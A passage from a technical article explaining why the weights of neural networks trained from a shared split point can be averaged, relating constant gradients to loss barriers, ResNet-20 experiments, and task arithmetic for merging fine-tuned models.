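| 50 | 1.06 | 74.6% | 1.71 | 89.3% |

A penalty of 10 brought the two models closer together with almost no loss of accuracy, while a penalty of 50 lowered accuracy by several points. On the sentiment task, a weak penalty moved the models further apart, so the relation between penalty and distance is less regular than the theory suggests.

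### Averaging the weights of two runs

Constant gradients would explain why the weights of some trained networks can be averaged. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) introduced a test in which a network trains up to some step $t'$ and then splits into two copies. Both copies finish training on the same data, but with different batch orders and different random alterations of the images. If the split comes late enough, averaging the two sets of final weights, number by number, gives a network that performs about as well as either copy. This usually starts to work for splits made early in training.

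There is no obvious reason why this should work, because a network is a highly nonlinear function of its weights. Averaging the outputs of two networks is a much safer and older method, but it requires running both. Jeffares and colleagues show that the two kinds of averaging agree if the gradients stay constant after the split. Let $\theta^1$ and $\theta^2$ be the final weights of the two copies. The collapsed formula applies to each copy and to any point between them, so

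$$f_{\frac12(\theta^1+\theta^2)}(x)=f_{\theta_{t'}}(x)+\nabla_\theta f_{\theta_{t'}}(x)\cdot\Big[\tfrac12(\theta^1-\theta_{t'})+\tfrac12(\theta^2-\theta_{t'})\Big]=\tfrac12 f_{\theta^1}(x)+\tfrac12 f_{\theta^2}(x).$$

When the gradients do change, the two-weight network shows how large the disagreement is. If the runs end at $(u_1,v_1)$ and $(u_2,v_2)$, then at $x=1$

$$\frac{u_1+u_2}{2}\cdot\frac{v_1+v_2}{2}-\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2}{2}=-\tfrac14\,(u_1-u_2)(v_1-v_2).$$

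The table gives three pairs of runs, all of which fit a label of 2 well.

| Run 1 | Run 2 | Average of the outputs | Output with averaged weights | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1.54, 1.30) | (1.56, 1.28) | 1.9994 | 1.9995 | +0.0001 |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.25 | +0.25 |
| (1.4, 1.4) | (−1.4, −1.4) | 1.96 | 0 | −1.96 |

Suppose both runs in the top row began at the usual starting point, $u=1$ and $v=0.5$. The gradient was $(0.5,\,1)$ there and is about $(1.29,\,1.55)$ by the end. Averaging the weights works almost perfectly despite this large change, because the gradient changed in nearly the same way in both runs. Constant gradients are therefore sufficient for averaging to work but not necessary. For a smooth network, the gap depends only on the distance between the two endpoints and the curvature along the line joining them. It is about $-\tfrac18\,d^\top H(x)\,d$, where $d=\theta^1-\theta^2$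 and $H(x)$ is the Hessian of the output.

The bottom row shows why networks trained from different starting points usually can't be averaged directly. Reversing the signs of both weights leaves the function unchanged, but averaging the two solutions gives a network that always outputs zero. Larger networks have many more equivalent solutions, because reordering the neurons in a layer doesn't change the output. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), averaging along a straight line typically requires either shared early training or reordering one network's neurons to match the other's.

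### From equal predictions to equal performance

The usual measure of whether weights can be averaged is the loss barrier. It compares the loss at each point on the line between the two sets of weights with the corresponding mixture of the runs' own losses:

$$\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta^1+(1-\alpha)\theta^2\big)-\alpha L(\theta^1)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta^2)\Big].$$

Two networks are linearly mode connected if this barrier is about zero.

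If the loss is convex in the outputs, as squared loss is, constant gradients guarantee that there is no barrier, because the loss of an average output can't exceed the average of the losses. For example, if two runs predict 1.8 and 2.2 for a label of 2, each has a loss of 0.02, while their average prediction of 2 has a loss of zero. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, so the same argument works for a classifier if the gradients of its logits are constant and we average the logits.

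Accuracy has no such guarantee. If one network narrowly prefers the right class and the other strongly prefers a wrong one, averaging their outputs gives the wrong answer. If this happened on most of the images on which they disagree, the averaged outputs would be less accurate than the two networks are on average. Jeffares and colleagues therefore assume that averaging outputs does not reduce accuracy, which they note is usually true in practice.

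### The ResNet-20 experiment

To test whether steady gradients explain the effect, Jeffares and colleagues repeated the original CIFAR-10 experiment with ResNet-20. Each run lasted 63,000 steps with batches of 128 images. They split runs at 12 points, from step 0 to step 25,100, and trained 216 networks in total. For each pair of networks, they tried 30 mixtures of the two sets of weights and compared the mixtures' accuracy with that of the two networks. They also measured the squared change in the gradients of the logits over the epoch (390 batches) after each split, averaged over 256 test images and over the weights in each layer.

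Averaging stopped reducing accuracy at about the point in training when the gradients became steadier in every layer. The timing matched most clearly for the output layer. The step size was first reduced at step 32,000, after all these gradient measurements, so smaller steps can't explain the steadier gradients. But some gradients kept changing after averaging had begun to work, so the networks never fully entered the constant-gradient regime.

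In a second version, the network first trained for 30,000 steps on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and then for 12,800 steps on CIFAR-10. Averaging harmed these pretrained networks much less. As the explanation predicts, the gradients in their hidden and output layers changed less than in the networks with random initial weights, and settled earlier. However, the gradients changed more in the BatchNorm layers, which standardise the signals inside a network and then rescale them with trainable parameters. Jeffares and colleagues conclude that steadier gradients may be connected with successful averaging but cannot fully explain it.

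The experiment also didn't measure everything the gap formula requires. It measured how far the gradients moved in the epoch after the split, but averaging depends on how much they differ between the two finished runs. Those runs may end closer together when the split comes later. Fort and colleagues did find that the later two copies split, the more alike their predictions were, even among splits late enough that no barrier remained.

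To study this divergence without the noise of different batches, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, made two copies of a network, slightly altered one, and trained both on the same batches in the same order. Altering a single weight early in training was enough to create a loss barrier between the two solutions, but the same alteration later in training was not. The distance between the final weights did not reliably predict the barrier. This is expected if the direction of the difference also matters.

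The loss can stay low along the line between two networks even though its curvature rises there. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) found this by repeating the split-run test with ResNet-110 on CIFAR-100. As the split came later in training, the rise in loss between the two runs disappeared first, while the rise in curvature persisted for later splits.

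### Fine-tuned models without constant gradients

Weight averaging is especially common with models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights, which are the shared checkpoint. Pretraining generally helps, and Kwok and colleagues found that pretrained networks were orders of magnitude less sensitive to small alterations than randomly initialised ones. They also found that longer pretraining made some language models more sensitive.

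Models fine-tuned on different tasks can also be combined. A task vector is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained ones, and task arithmetic adds several task vectors to the pretrained model to give it several skills. Plain averaging is the special case in which each of $k$ task vectors is multiplied by $1/k$. *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space* (2023) found that linearised models, whose gradients are constant by construction, were better suited to task arithmetic than ordinary ones. But it attributes the success of task arithmetic to a different property, weight disentanglement, which emerges during pretraining and means that each task vector changes the outputs mainly on its own task's inputs. Task arithmetic also worked on ordinary CLIP models, although, as Jeffares and colleagues point out, their gradients were not constant.

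Making the gradients constant may also reduce accuracy on the individual tasks. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned in linearised form performed about as well as ordinarily fine-tuned ones in most cases. But on Hidekel and Raviv's six image tasks, linearised models averaged 87.5 per cent accuracy, against 93.8 per cent for ordinary ones.

Those six tasks provide the clearest evidence that merging doesn't need constant gradients. Hidekel and Raviv added a fifth of one task's vector to a model fine-tuned on another task and compared the actual change in the outputs with two first-order estimates. They measured agreement by the cosine, which is 1 when two changes have the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. The cosine was 0.95 with gradients from the fine-tuned model but only 0.12 with gradients from the pretrained model. Yet the best method for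 merging all six models, which also adjusted how much of each task vector to add, produced a single network with an average accuracy of 91.5 per cent, higher than the six separate linearised models achieved. In small trials with language models fine-tuned by LoRA, the pretrained gradients were more informative, with cosines from 0.11 to 0.68.

Distance alone does not explain why the pretrained gradients failed. Gradients taken at a point equally far from the fine-tuned model, but in a random direction, gave a cosine of 0.945, almost as high as the fine-tuned model's own gradients. The gradients were nearly constant in most directions and changed mainly along the path that fine-tuning had followed. Where gradients are taken therefore matters when they are used to improve a merge. Starting from one standard merging method, Hidekel and Raviv used gradients at the merged model to choose how much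 of each task vector to add, which raised accuracy by 3.1 points. Using the pretrained model's gradients instead lowered it by 3.8 points.
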